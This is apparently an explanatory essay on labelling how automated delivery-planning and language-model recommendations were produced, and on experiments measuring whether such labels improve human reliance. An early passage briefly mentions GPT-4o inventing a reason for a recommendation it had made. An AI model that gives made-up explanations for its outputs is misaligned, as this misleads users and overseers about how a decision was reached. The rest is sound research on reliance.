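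Learning systems are harder to challenge because nobody can calculate the true value of an alternative on the spot. Similarly, Liu and colleagues expect editing to be less useful for machine learning because users are unlikely to know enough to compare two solutions. If a search uses learned estimates, a dispatcher who can't find a better load than the one it chose has tested the search but not the estimates. A chart of rising rewards during training has the same flaw as the falling line, because it doesn't show how high the rewards could have gone.

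A learning system can answer "why not?" from its log, but the answer may be that the alternative looks better. If the system recommends route B to the hospital and the dispatcher asks, "Why not route A?", an accurate reply is that route A has the better record and the system recommended route B partly to test it. Software built on the assumption that every recommendation beats its alternatives would have to make up a reason, as GPT-4o did for semester 3. The program that writes the answer therefore needs access to the log.

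## How much a user should rely on each kind of result

A dispatcher who has read the disclosure still has to decide whether to send the recommended load. The method label is evidence about how good the load is, and it is useful only if it leads to better decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats explanations in general as information meant to improve a person's decisions. On this view, a label's value is the average result with it minus the average result without it.

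### What the label is worth

The figures in this example are invented. The best possible plan for a day's deliveries scores 100, and the dispatcher's own plan scores 90. In 15% of cases, the program leaves out something that matters, such as a closed road, and its plan scores 60 whichever method produced it.

| Kind of result | Share of recommendations | Score if nothing is missing | Score if something is missing | Average |
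|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, run finished | 60% | 100 | 60 | 94 |
| Heuristic | 30% | 92 | 60 | 87.2 |
| Exploratory | 10% | 80 | 60 | 77 |

Without a label, the dispatcher can't tell these results apart. Following every recommendation scores 90.26 on average (0.6 × 94 + 0.3 × 87.2 + 0.1 × 77), slightly better than the 90 from ignoring them all. With the label, the dispatcher can follow the exact results and use the depot's own plan on the other days, which scores 92.4 (0.6 × 94 + 0.4 × 90). The label therefore raises the average score by 2.14 points, 1.30 from avoiding the trials and 0.84 from avoiding the heuristic plans.

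The label could be worth at most that much here, because the calculation assumes that the dispatcher uses it perfectly. Somebody who judges methods by how sophisticated they sound, as the participants in Cologne seem to have done, would gain less. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) allow for this kind of problem in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, which models when AI assistance helps or harms decisions. The person in their model has private information and a recommendation, but may combine the two badly.

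The calculation also counts only today's deliveries, so it leaves out what later plans gain from a trial.

### When the label stops mattering

Suppose the firm improves its heuristic so that it averages 96 when nothing is missing. The heuristic's overall average then rises to 90.6, just above the dispatcher's own 90, so the dispatcher should now follow heuristic results as well as exact ones. Telling the two apart no longer adds any value, but the exploration label is still worth 1.3 points. The switch happens when the heuristic's average with nothing missing reaches about 95.3.

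The label's value also depends on how often the program leaves something out. Here are the original figures again, with only that share changed:

| Share of cases with something missing | Exact average | Heuristic average | Worth following | Value of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 92 | Exact and heuristic | 1.00 |
| 5% | 98 | 90.4 | Exact and heuristic | 1.10 |
| 15% | 94 | 87.2 | Exact only | 2.14 |
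| 20% | 92 | 85.6 | Exact only | 1.20 |
| 30% | 88 | 82.4 | Neither | 0 |

Above 25%, the dispatcher does better to ignore even a proven optimum, because too many of the proofs answer the wrong question.

There is no general figure for how often a solver reports an optimal result that is wrong, but Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this for programs written by language models. In *Right Answers, Costly Models*, they had 11 models write solver programs for 561 planning problems. Of the 4,602 programs that ended with the status OPTIMAL, 338 (7.3%) returned the wrong value. Experts had reviewed the problem descriptions for clarity, so a hurried message from a depot would probably lead to more errors.

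On harder problems, the rate can be far worse. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3.2's programs gave the solver a feasible problem 91.1% of the time but described the right problem only 0.5% of the time. A firm has to measure its own rate, perhaps by comparing a sample of old problem records with what the drivers found on those days.

### Check the problem first

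If the dispatcher can spot the missing factor and use the depot's own plan on those days, the average with a proven optimum rises from 94 to 98.5 (0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 90), so checking the optimum adds 4.5 points.

A real check will usually be worth less than a perfect one. One that catches half the omissions gains 2.25 points. False alarms reduce the gain, because throwing away a sound exact plan loses 10 points. But if there is time to correct the problem and run the solver again, the dispatcher gets the plan worth 100, and a perfect check is worth 6 points.

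Across all three kinds of result, checking the problem gains more than reading the label:

| What the dispatcher does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Follows everything | 90.26 |
| Uses the label | 92.40 |
| Checks the problem | 94.76 |
| Does both | 95.61 |

Once the dispatcher has checked the problem, heuristic plans average 91.7 and are worth following too. The label then adds only 0.85, all of it from turning down trials.

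These figures suggest an order for the dispatcher's questions:

1. Does the problem statement match today's job?
2. How far short could the plan be, judging by its gap or the method's track record?
3. What kind of method produced it, and is it a trial?

The method comes last because a user who has an optimality gap or a good track record usually doesn't need it. If a bound proves that a heuristic plan is worth at least 97% of the best, the dispatcher can follow it without caring that a heuristic found it. A plan from an exact solver that stopped with a 40% gap offers much less assurance. The method matters most when there is neither a gap nor a track record. It also matters when the recommendation could be a trial, because a system with an excellent record may still have picked today's option to learn from it.

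Software can do part of the first check. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* describes ReLoop, a method that changes a constraint and checks whether the answer changes. For the van, it could lower the weight limit from 10 kg to 9 kg. If the best value stays at 49 when it should fall to 36, the program isn't using the limit. If a limit has plenty of slack, too small a change may not affect the answer, and the test can't find a rule that nobody thought to include. ReLoop raised a Claude Opus model's share of correct programs from 22.6% to 31.1%, so more than two-thirds were still wrong.

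### Knowing something the program doesn't

The dispatcher's best reason to depart from a recommendation is private information, a relevant fact that the program lacks. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong write in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people don't use such facts well. They expected people to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm the same weight whether or not they had information it lacked.

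Suppose a shop's program forecasts sales of 100 on an ordinary day. The manager guesses 120 for no particular reason, splits the difference and orders 110. Sales are 100, so the order is 10 too high. On the day of a street festival that the program doesn't know about, it forecasts 100 again. The manager expects 140, splits the difference again and orders 120. Sales are 140, so the order is 20 too low. The manager relied too little on the program on the first day and too much on the second.

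In an online experiment with demand forecasts for 20 products, Balakrishnan and colleagues confirmed that people tend to average the algorithm's forecast with their own, which raised forecast errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which information the algorithm used reduced errors by 25%, even when the algorithm itself remained a black box. In a third, encouraging people to stop averaging and adjust the algorithm's forecast only for what they privately knew reduced errors by 34%.

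The second result is the most useful for a disclosure because it suggests that listing the inputs can improve decisions even if the method isn't explained. It supports notices like the running app's warning about street-light data.

The wording of the question can also help. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it hasn't used, instead of asking for their own forecast. The shop manager would answer 0 on the ordinary day and 40 on the day of the festival. The paper proves that this question leads to more accurate predictions in simplified models where human judgement contains random error.

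A van load can't be averaged this way, since there is no plan halfway between loading A and loading B with C. The equivalent would be to swap a parcel or two every morning regardless of what the dispatcher knows. The screen could instead display the question "What do you know about today's deliveries that isn't listed here?" If the answer is "nothing", the dispatcher should leave a proven load alone. If the customer for C has just cancelled, the dispatcher should enter that and run the program again.

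Having to name the missing fact also guards against overconfidence. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) studied fact-checking and found that people responded too little to AI predictions mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information, and less because they distrusted the AI.

Still, real experts often know something extra. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University who used algorithmic alerts about struggling students. It estimates that two in three of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context that the algorithm lacked. The advisers' notes mention students' money problems and personal circumstances, for example. The word "plausibly" matters because the statistical test can rule out this kind of expertise but can't prove it. Even so, a firm that banned all departures from its program's advice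 would risk losing this knowledge.

### Language-model advice without a proof or a record

Some recommendations have no proof, bound, track record or known right answer. A firm might ask a language model whether to buy a second van or hire another driver, and never find out how the other choice would have gone. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose a "reliance certificate" for such cases. It records whether the model's preference stays the same when the question is changed but, unlike a solver's certificate, doesn't prove anything about the answer.

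It estimates how widely a recommendation is supported, which they call epistemic warrant. The tests have four tiers, shown here for the question "Is a laptop or a tablet preferable for college students?"

| Tier | What changes | Example | Category if the preference reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | The same question, ten more times | No Warrant |
| T1 | The wording or order, but not the decision | "Is a tablet or a laptop preferable?" | No Warrant |
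| T2 | The case becomes narrower | Engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| T3 | The case becomes broader or shifts to a related one | High-school students | Basic Warrant |

The earliest tier with a reversal decides the category, and a recommendation with no reversals receives Strong Warrant. Some T1 questions ask which option is worse, and the model fails these if it names the option it recommended.

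After a No Warrant result, the user has to find out whether there is any basis for the recommendation. The two options may also be close, in which case the choice may not matter much. After Conditional Warrant, the user has to find out which narrower case applies, for instance whether the student is an engineer. Basic Warrant supports the recommendation for the case in the question, but the user should be wary of extending it to other cases. Strong Warrant supports it more broadly, but only across the cases tested.

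In the main version, another language model wrote the altered questions, and each certificate took about 31 answers from the model under test. That much computation is reasonable for a decision about a second van, but for a van load it makes more sense to run a solver.

### How well the certificate did

Vardi and Sedoc first checked the altered questions with 18 raters, most of whom agreed with the intended tier for 23 of 24 questions.

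They then tested six models on 40 questions that experts had written or reviewed, ten per category. The average certificate rose or stayed level from each of the experts' categories to the next, and the trend was statistically significant for five models. Exact matches with the experts' category ranged from 30% for GPT-4.1 nano to 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 25% for random assignment. The individual categories are therefore rough, even with the best model.

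For 30 of these questions, the experts had also named the better option, so the results come closer to testing whether the advice was right. Every recommendation that passed both T0 and T1 matched the experts' choice. This is encouraging, but the questions were meant to have clear answers, so the models had few chances to be consistently wrong.

On another 100 questions, Vardi and Sedoc compared the certificates with how far people agreed on an answer. Stronger certificates went with more agreement for all seven models tested, and the correlation was significant for six, ranging from 0.37 to 0.59. But agreement is a weak substitute for correctness. For example, people split 12 to 10 on whether an electric car or a train is more energy efficient per person, which evidence can settle better than a vote. The certificates also differed on this question, with both Claude models receiving Strong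 Warrant and GPT-4.1 nano receiving No Warrant.

The certificate does seem to add information beyond a model's stated confidence. One question asked whether it is better for an artist to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both reported 100% confidence but failed T0 and T1. Across the 100 questions, adding the certificate to stated confidence significantly improved the prediction of human agreement for five of the seven models.

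The broadest tier has the least support. Adding T3 to the other tests didn't significantly improve the prediction for any model, perhaps because few recommendations received Basic Warrant.

### Stable and wrong

Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a model that always recommends the laptop for a bad reason will pass every test, and that a "stubborn" model could receive Strong Warrant for everything. They add that testing too few variations can only make a recommendation look better supported than it is. Their tests cover choices between two options, and they leave open whether people who see a certificate make better decisions.

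Models repeat the same wrong answer often enough to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for factual questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 extra attempts. Among the Qwen and Llama models they tested, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent ones or slightly more. A detector that relied on disagreement between answers was about as good as chance at finding the consistent errors. The models are old, but the detector would have the same problem with any model, because consistent errors produce no disagreement to detect.

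Agreement among a model's repeated answers still carries some information. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with a score between 0.61 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that agreement is evidence of varying strength and doesn't guarantee that an answer is right.

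Consistency alone is also a poor reason to choose a model. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten models accepted their own earlier work. In one test, a model wrote an example of a concept and then judged whether the example was valid. The more consistent models repeated more of a set of medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. This pattern appeared when comparing models but not when comparing topics within one model, and the study doesn't show that consistency caused the mistakes. It also measured a different kind of consistency than the reliance certificate does.

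How much a Strong Warrant should raise a user's reliance depends on how much more often right recommendations pass the tests than wrong ones do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of a model's recommendations are right. If half of the right ones and a fifth of the wrong ones pass every test, a recommendation that passes has a 91% chance of being right (0.40 / 0.44). If wrong ones pass as often as right ones, the chance stays at 80%. A firm can't measure these pass rates on questions with no known right answer, so it would have to estimate them on similar questions that do have one.

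A second model can expose some errors that repetition misses. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. But agreement between two models isn't independent confirmation. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. For an expensive decision, the user needs evidence from outside the models, such as a quote for the van or the depot's own delivery records.

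### What to check for each kind of result

For every row of this table, the user should first check that the problem or question matches the real situation.

| Kind of result | What to check next | How far to rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, run finished | Facts the program lacks | Follow it, and don't spend time looking for a better plan |
| Unfinished or heuristic, with a bound | The most that a better plan could gain | Follow it if that possible loss is acceptable |
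| Heuristic, with a track record | Results on problems like today's, including the worst | Follow it if the record beats the user's own plans |
| Heuristic, with neither | The score of the user's own plan on the same figures | Treat it as a suggestion and use the better plan |
| Learning system's highest estimate | The number of similar cases, and whether conditions have changed | Follow it if the evidence is ample and recent |
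| Exploratory trial | The best-known alternative and the cost of a bad result today | Accept it only if the user can afford the loss and thinks the learning is worth it |
| Language-model advice without a solver | Reversals when the question changes, then outside evidence | Don't rely on it if rewording reverses it; otherwise use it as a starting point |

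## Testing whether a disclosure improves reliance

A firm can test a draft disclosure before release. A common error is to show it to some users, ask how much they trust the program, and count a higher score as success. The progress display at Monash would have passed that test, even though it raised trust in the poor solver.

Trust scores are only weakly related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but their answers explained only 18% of the variation in behaviour. Those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the system less, so a firm that aims for high scores could discourage the users who check. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and concluded that impressions such as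 trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

### Counting changes of mind

In 20 of those 22 studies, participants give a first answer, see the advice and then give a final answer. For numerical answers, researchers can calculate the weight on advice, the 0-to-1 measure from the Cologne experiments.

This ratio becomes erratic when the first answer is close to the advice. If someone forecasts 998, sees advice of 1,000 and settles on 990, the formula gives (990 − 998) / (1,000 − 998), or −4, and one such value can distort an average. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore left out rounds in which the first answer and the advice differed by less than five units. In the remaining rounds, it raised ratios below 0 to 0 and lowered ratios above 1 to 1. A firm should choose such rules before it sees the data.

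A choice of van load can't move partway toward the advice, so the equivalent measure is the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people change their first answer to match the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that both measures describe how people rely on advice, but that it is harder to judge whether that reliance is appropriate. For example, an average weight of 0.5 could come from people who give every recommendation 0.5, or from people who give good ones 0.8 and bad ones 0.2.

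Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these possibilities with two shares:

```
wrong first answers corrected  =  switches to the right advice
                                  / cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

right first answers kept       =  refusals of the wrong advice
                                  / cases with a right first answer and wrong advice
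```

They call the first relative AI reliance and the second relative self-reliance. Both leave out cases where the advice matches the person's first answer, because nobody can tell from those whether the person relied on the advice or their own judgement.

Here is an invented test with 60 cases in which the user and the program disagree and one of them is right:

| | Without the label | With the label |
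|---|---|---|
| User wrong, advice right (40 cases): user switches | 28 (70%) | 26 (65%) |
| User right, advice wrong (20 cases): user holds firm | 8 (40%) | 15 (75%) |
| Right final answers (of 60) | 36 | 41 |
| Cases in which the user follows the advice (of 60) | 40 | 31 |

Users with the label get five more answers right. They accept much less bad advice, though they also reject a little more good advice. A firm that wanted people to use its program more would still drop the label, based on the last row.

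Whether the label helps depends on how often the program is wrong. The label leads to 5 fewer right answers per 100 pieces of good advice and 35 more per 100 pieces of bad advice, so it helps only while good advice outnumbers bad by less than seven to one. If the program were right in 56 of the 60 disagreements, the label would lead to about three right answers being lost and about one being gained.

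Test cases often have a different mix of good and bad advice from real use. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI system that was right 86% of the time, but they chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on only half. Including so many errors is an efficient way to learn how people treat bad advice. But to predict the effect in practice, a firm has to apply the two shares to the mix its own users will get.

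In that experiment, people corrected 38.9% of their wrong first answers when the words behind each prediction were highlighted, compared with 29.6% when they weren't. They kept 69.5% of their right first answers with highlighting and 71.9% without it, a small difference that could easily be chance. Trust scores were almost identical (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so measuring trust with a questionnaire would not have revealed the change. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people weren't simply following the AI more often. That conclusion seems too confident, because with about 100 people per group, the data are also compatible with a ten-point fall in the share of right answers kept.

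Other explanations raise one share but lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people corrected more of their wrong answers when explanations included examples than when they only listed features. But they kept fewer of their right answers than people who saw no explanation.

### When answers differ in degree

Counting right and wrong answers works for fake reviews, but a van load can be slightly or much worse than the best one. A natural measure for van loads is value lost, which is the value of the best load minus the value of the load the user finally chose. If nobody knows the best load, the better of the user's own load and the program's can be used instead.

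Counting right choices and adding up losses can rank dispatchers differently. Suppose the program's load is worth 5 more than the dispatcher's on eight mornings and 60 less on the other two. A dispatcher who follows the program every day makes eight right choices and loses 120 compared with choosing the better load every morning. Another who follows it on only five of the eight good mornings and rejects it on both bad ones makes seven right choices but loses only 15.

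Measuring value lost also gives harmless mistakes little weight. If the two loads are worth nearly the same, it hardly matters which one goes in the van, but a test that treated every rejected recommendation as a failure would still count the rejection.

### The best a user could have done

Forty-one right answers out of 60 may still be a poor result if users could have done much better with the same information. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal user who must choose between their own answer and the program's. They start from two reference points:

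- **The baseline** is the better of two fixed policies, always following the program or always keeping one's own answer.
- **The benchmark** is the expected score of somebody who draws the correct conclusion from all the available information in each case.

In the invented test, always following the program gives 40 right answers and never following it gives 20, so the baseline is 40. Suppose the label is "proven" in 30 cases and "heuristic" in the other 30. The advice is right in 28 of the proven cases and 12 of the heuristic ones. In the two proven cases where it is wrong, somebody entered the wrong weight limit. An ideal user who has only the label follows the advice when it is labeled "proven" and otherwise keeps their own answer, which gives 28 + 18 = 46 right answers.

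The real users got 41, which is 5 fewer. To find out why, Guo and colleagues calculate what an ideal user would score if they had to follow the program exactly as often as the real users did. The real users followed it 31 times, so the ideal user follows it on all 30 proven loads and one heuristic load, and scores 45.8.

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Ideal user | 46 |
| Ideal user who follows the program 31 times | 45.8 |
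| Real users, who follow it 31 times | 41 |

The difference between the first two rows, 0.2, is the reliance loss, which comes from following the program too often or too rarely. The difference between the last two, 4.8, is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Urging these users to raise or lower their trust in the program would achieve almost nothing, because they already follow it about the right number of times. They need help recognizing the loads on which they should follow it.

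The benchmark is hard to estimate because users also know things that aren't on the label. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate it twice. The low estimate sorts cases into a few groups, much as the label does here. The high estimate treats every case as unique, which in effect assumes that the ideal user always chooses correctly, so it would be 60 in this example. That ideal user would follow the program 40 times. The real users would now appear to follow it too rarely, with a reliance loss of 9 and a discrimination loss of 10. A firm should report both estimates and be wary of any conclusion that holds under only one.

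The high estimate is especially unrealistic for planning problems, because a perfect reasoner who saw the list of parcels could work out the best load without any program.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from earlier experiments and in one case reached a different diagnosis. Bansal and colleagues had given people AI advice on questions from a law-school admission test, and suspected that explanations didn't help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI too often, but nearly all the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

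Another of the experiments, by Lai and Tan, was poorly suited to showing that people and AI do better together. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little by adding their own judgement to the AI's. Before it recruits anyone, a firm can calculate how far an ideal reader of the label would beat the baseline on the chosen cases. If that margin is small, the test can't show much benefit, however good the wording is.

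### Crossing quality with disclosure

To find out what a method label does, a test has to vary the true quality of the recommendations separately from what users learn about them. That requires good and poor recommendations from every kind of method:

| Method | Good recommendation | Poor recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, run finished | Somebody entered the problem correctly | The weight limit is wrong or a parcel is missing |
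| Heuristic | The rule happens to find the best load | The rule gets stuck on a worse load |
| Exploratory | Later records show that the trial option is better | Later records show that it is worse |

These can all be real results with true labels, so the firm doesn't have to deceive anyone. Participants need a fair chance to notice when a proof assumes a wrong limit, for instance by seeing a message about a toolbox in the van.

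The other half of the design is the text. For parcel A, worth 36, the five versions could be:

| Disclosure | Text |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "Recommended load: A." |
| Method only | "A simple rule chose this load without checking whether a better one exists." |
| Quality only | "This load is worth 36, and no allowed load is worth more than 56." |
| Both | The method sentence and the quality sentence |
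| Neutral | "This load is for van 3, which leaves the depot at 6:40 this morning." |

The neutral text controls for the possibility that any extra sentence makes a program seem more trustworthy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which explanations without useful content raised trust. The neutral sentence shouldn't praise or belittle the program, because descriptions can affect people's preferences too. *Who is the Expert?* reports that changing only the descriptions of the human and the algorithm made people favour algorithms in one experiment and avoid them in another. The version with both sentences is twice as long, so the firm can add neutral sentences to the others, except "Nothing", to match its length.

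The test then runs as follows:

1. Collect past mornings for which somebody has since worked out the best load, and choose some for each of the six kinds of recommendation.
2. Calculate the baseline and the benchmark for this set.
3. Assign each participant at random to one of the five texts, and give everyone all six kinds of recommendation.
4. Let participants choose a load, show them the recommendation with its text, and let them choose again. Pay them according to the value of the final load.
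5. Compare the groups on value lost, then on the two shares, using rules that the firm wrote down before the first participant started.

Comparing "Method only" with "Neutral" shows whether the meaning of the method text matters. Comparing "Both" with "Quality only" shows whether naming the method adds anything once users know how good the load is. A label that improves calibration should widen the gap between how often people follow good recommendations and how often they follow poor ones.

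Equal numbers of each kind help show why people respond as they do, but they aren't realistic, because proven loads are usually good. Before deciding on release, the firm should weight the results by how often each kind occurs at the depot.

### What simpler designs miss

If every recommendation in a test is sound, as in Cologne, a label that persuades people to accept everything will look ideal.

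The Monash experiments varied the solver's quality but did not label its method, so they could show whether people recognised a poor solver, but not whether the word "heuristic" would have helped them do so or discouraged them from relying on a good one.

A test is also flawed if method and quality change together. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that trust in a conventional planning program rose from 5.68 to 6.27 during the experiment, while trust in a language model stayed at about 4. The paper attributes this to how correct the plans were. Such a comparison can't show how people would have reacted to the same plan under the other planner's name.

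No published experiment appears to compare exact, heuristic and exploratory labels directly. Two related papers varied other facts about the method. *Preventing algorithm aversion* reports five studies with 1,167 participants, who used algorithms more when the algorithms were labelled as learning. But that label implies that accuracy will improve, whereas an exploration label implies that the current recommendation may be worse so that later ones can improve. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) tested whether who selected a model's inputs affects how often people switch to its prediction, which concerns how the model was built, not how it reached a particular answer.

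### Comprehension, first answers and sample size

A label can fail because people don't read it, because they misunderstand it, or because they understand it and respond badly. Comprehension questions help separate these causes. For example, after reading "A simple rule chose this load", participants could be asked "Might a better load exist?" Mishra and colleagues gave participants two attempts at a comprehension check and excluded the 12 who failed both. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked participants to pick out the features mentioned in the AI advice each time they saw it.

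These checks make people read more carefully than they would at work. The firm should also report results for all participants, since at work it can't exclude dispatchers who misunderstand the screen. It could also put the questions at the end for some participants, to see whether the label still works when nothing has prompted them to study it.

Asking for a first answer has a similar side effect. It makes people think about the problem before they see the advice, while a busy dispatcher may look at the recommendation straight away. Researchers could measure how much this matters by adding a group that sees the recommendation immediately, although they couldn't calculate the two shares for that group.

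The smaller the effect the firm wants to detect, the more participants it needs. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, the share of right answers typically varied by 11.5 percentage points from person to person. With that much variation, the firm needs about 83 people per group, or 415 for all five texts, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two texts. Detecting a three-point difference takes about 230 per group, or 1,150 in total. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average.

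A pilot gives a better idea of the variation in the firm's own task. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, used a pilot with 72 people to work out that they needed 75 to 100 participants, and aimed for 120. Each participant compared several AI advisers, which usually requires fewer people than comparing separate groups.

Adding participants doesn't make up for having too few cases. Each participant in Mishra and colleagues' experiment saw about four pieces of wrong advice, drawn from a total of only 16. Results varied widely between cases, so a few unusual ones could have shifted the estimate of how well people catch errors.

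### A preregistered test of extra detail

Mishra and colleagues' study is a good model in other respects too. They preregistered it, publicly filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. They also varied a display that, like a method disclosure, showed something about how an AI system reached its advice.

The 240 participants judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car three times: from the photographs, from the technical details and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict. Half also saw the two separate verdicts, and half of each group got written explanations. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so participants couldn't use agreement to tell whether the AI was right.

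| What participants saw | Right decisions | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% |
| All three verdicts, with explanations | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% |

The second and third columns show that people with the fuller display followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This raised their score in the first column because the AI was usually right. If it had been right less than about 47% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered their score.

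Even with the fuller display, people were less accurate than the baseline of accepting every verdict without looking at the car, which would have been right 75% of the time.

Showing the separate verdicts affected participants when the verdicts agreed, but had almost no effect when they conflicted. When the verdicts agreed, participants followed right advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) but also rejected wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%). Tsuchiya and Baba, who gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI systems, also found that strong agreement led to overreliance. A line such as "20 runs gave the same load" could easily lead a dispatcher to rely too much on the recommendation.

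The preregistered results are less dramatic than this breakdown. Showing the separate verdicts raised the share of right decisions by an average of 2.2 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. The explanations had a small but statistically significant effect. The breakdown into right and wrong advice was a planned secondary analysis, but it should be part of the main test for a method disclosure.

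Mishra and colleagues also didn't ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice. Some participants who followed correct advice may already have reached the same view, so the figures don't measure Schemmer and colleagues' two shares. Participants also never learned whether their decisions were right, so they couldn't find out that agreement was a useless clue.

### Repeated use with feedback

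Dispatchers use a program every day and see some of the results. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, studied this kind of use with 51 gig drivers, who deliver food or carry passengers for apps such as Uber and DoorDash. For seven days, a tool recommended which hours to work. It averaged past earnings for each hour and then solved an optimisation problem to find the schedule with the highest estimated earnings. The researchers deliberately didn't emphasise to the drivers that the tool used optimisation, so the study isn't a test of a method label. It varied how the tool presented uncertainty:

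| Version | Trust before use (1 to 5) | Trust during use (1 to 5) | Reliance during use (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate for the week | 3.34 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| One estimate for each day | 3.63 | 3.08 | 0.60 |
| Estimates with a range | 4.18 | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| Range and cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 0.59 |

(The figures for trust and reliance during use are estimates from a statistical model that also takes account of the drivers' earnings.)

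The cautious version replaced "you will earn" with the average that "a driver following this schedule will earn". Participants trusted this version least during use, but relied on it significantly more than on the weekly estimate. They trusted the version with only a range most at the start, so a firm that ran a single questionnaire on the first day would have chosen that version.

These figures should be treated with caution. Each version had only about 13 drivers, and just 33 of the 51 completed all seven days. Drivers counted as relying on the tool if they planned to use it at least as much the next day and filled in the next day's survey, so a driver who forgot the survey counted as not relying on it. Dropouts also distort the trust scores, because drivers who lost faith in the tool may have left instead of reporting low trust. Any long test of a disclosure will face this problem, so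 it should record what people do, such as which load they send, even after they stop answering questions.

The drivers were more likely to keep relying on the tool after days when they felt they had earned at least as much as it had estimated. Three of the seven drivers interviewed said that the first day or two affected their willingness to follow it for the rest of the study.

But drivers can't tell from their earnings whether they followed the best schedule, only whether the estimate was accurate. They can earn less than expected while working the best hours available, or more than expected while missing better ones. Similarly, the takings from a van load don't show whether another load would have brought in more. A realistic test should give participants only the feedback they would get at work. Researchers could also tell a second group the value of the best load after each case, to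 see whether people can learn what the labels mean with that extra feedback.

The test should also give some participants a run of bad luck early on. If a user stops using proven loads because a customer refused a parcel on the second morning, the disclosure hasn't made clear what the proof covers.

### Testing with the people who will use it

In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people, often recruited online. They may respond differently from a dispatcher who has loaded vans for ten years. Mishra and colleagues excluded professional car dealers from their study, and even among the remaining participants, those who knew more about cars rejected more of the AI's wrong advice.

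A depot may have only six dispatchers, far too few to split into five groups. The firm can use online participants to narrow the choice to two texts, then give each dispatcher many cases with each text. Half the dispatchers should start with one text and half with the other, because someone who has read that a simple rule chooses the loads will still remember it after the sentence is removed.

These cases should be replays of past mornings. The test must include poor recommendations to show whether dispatchers reject them, and the firm should not use those for vans that are about to leave. Replays also let the firm include what the dispatchers knew on the day, such as a cancelled order or a blocked road, which online participants could not know.
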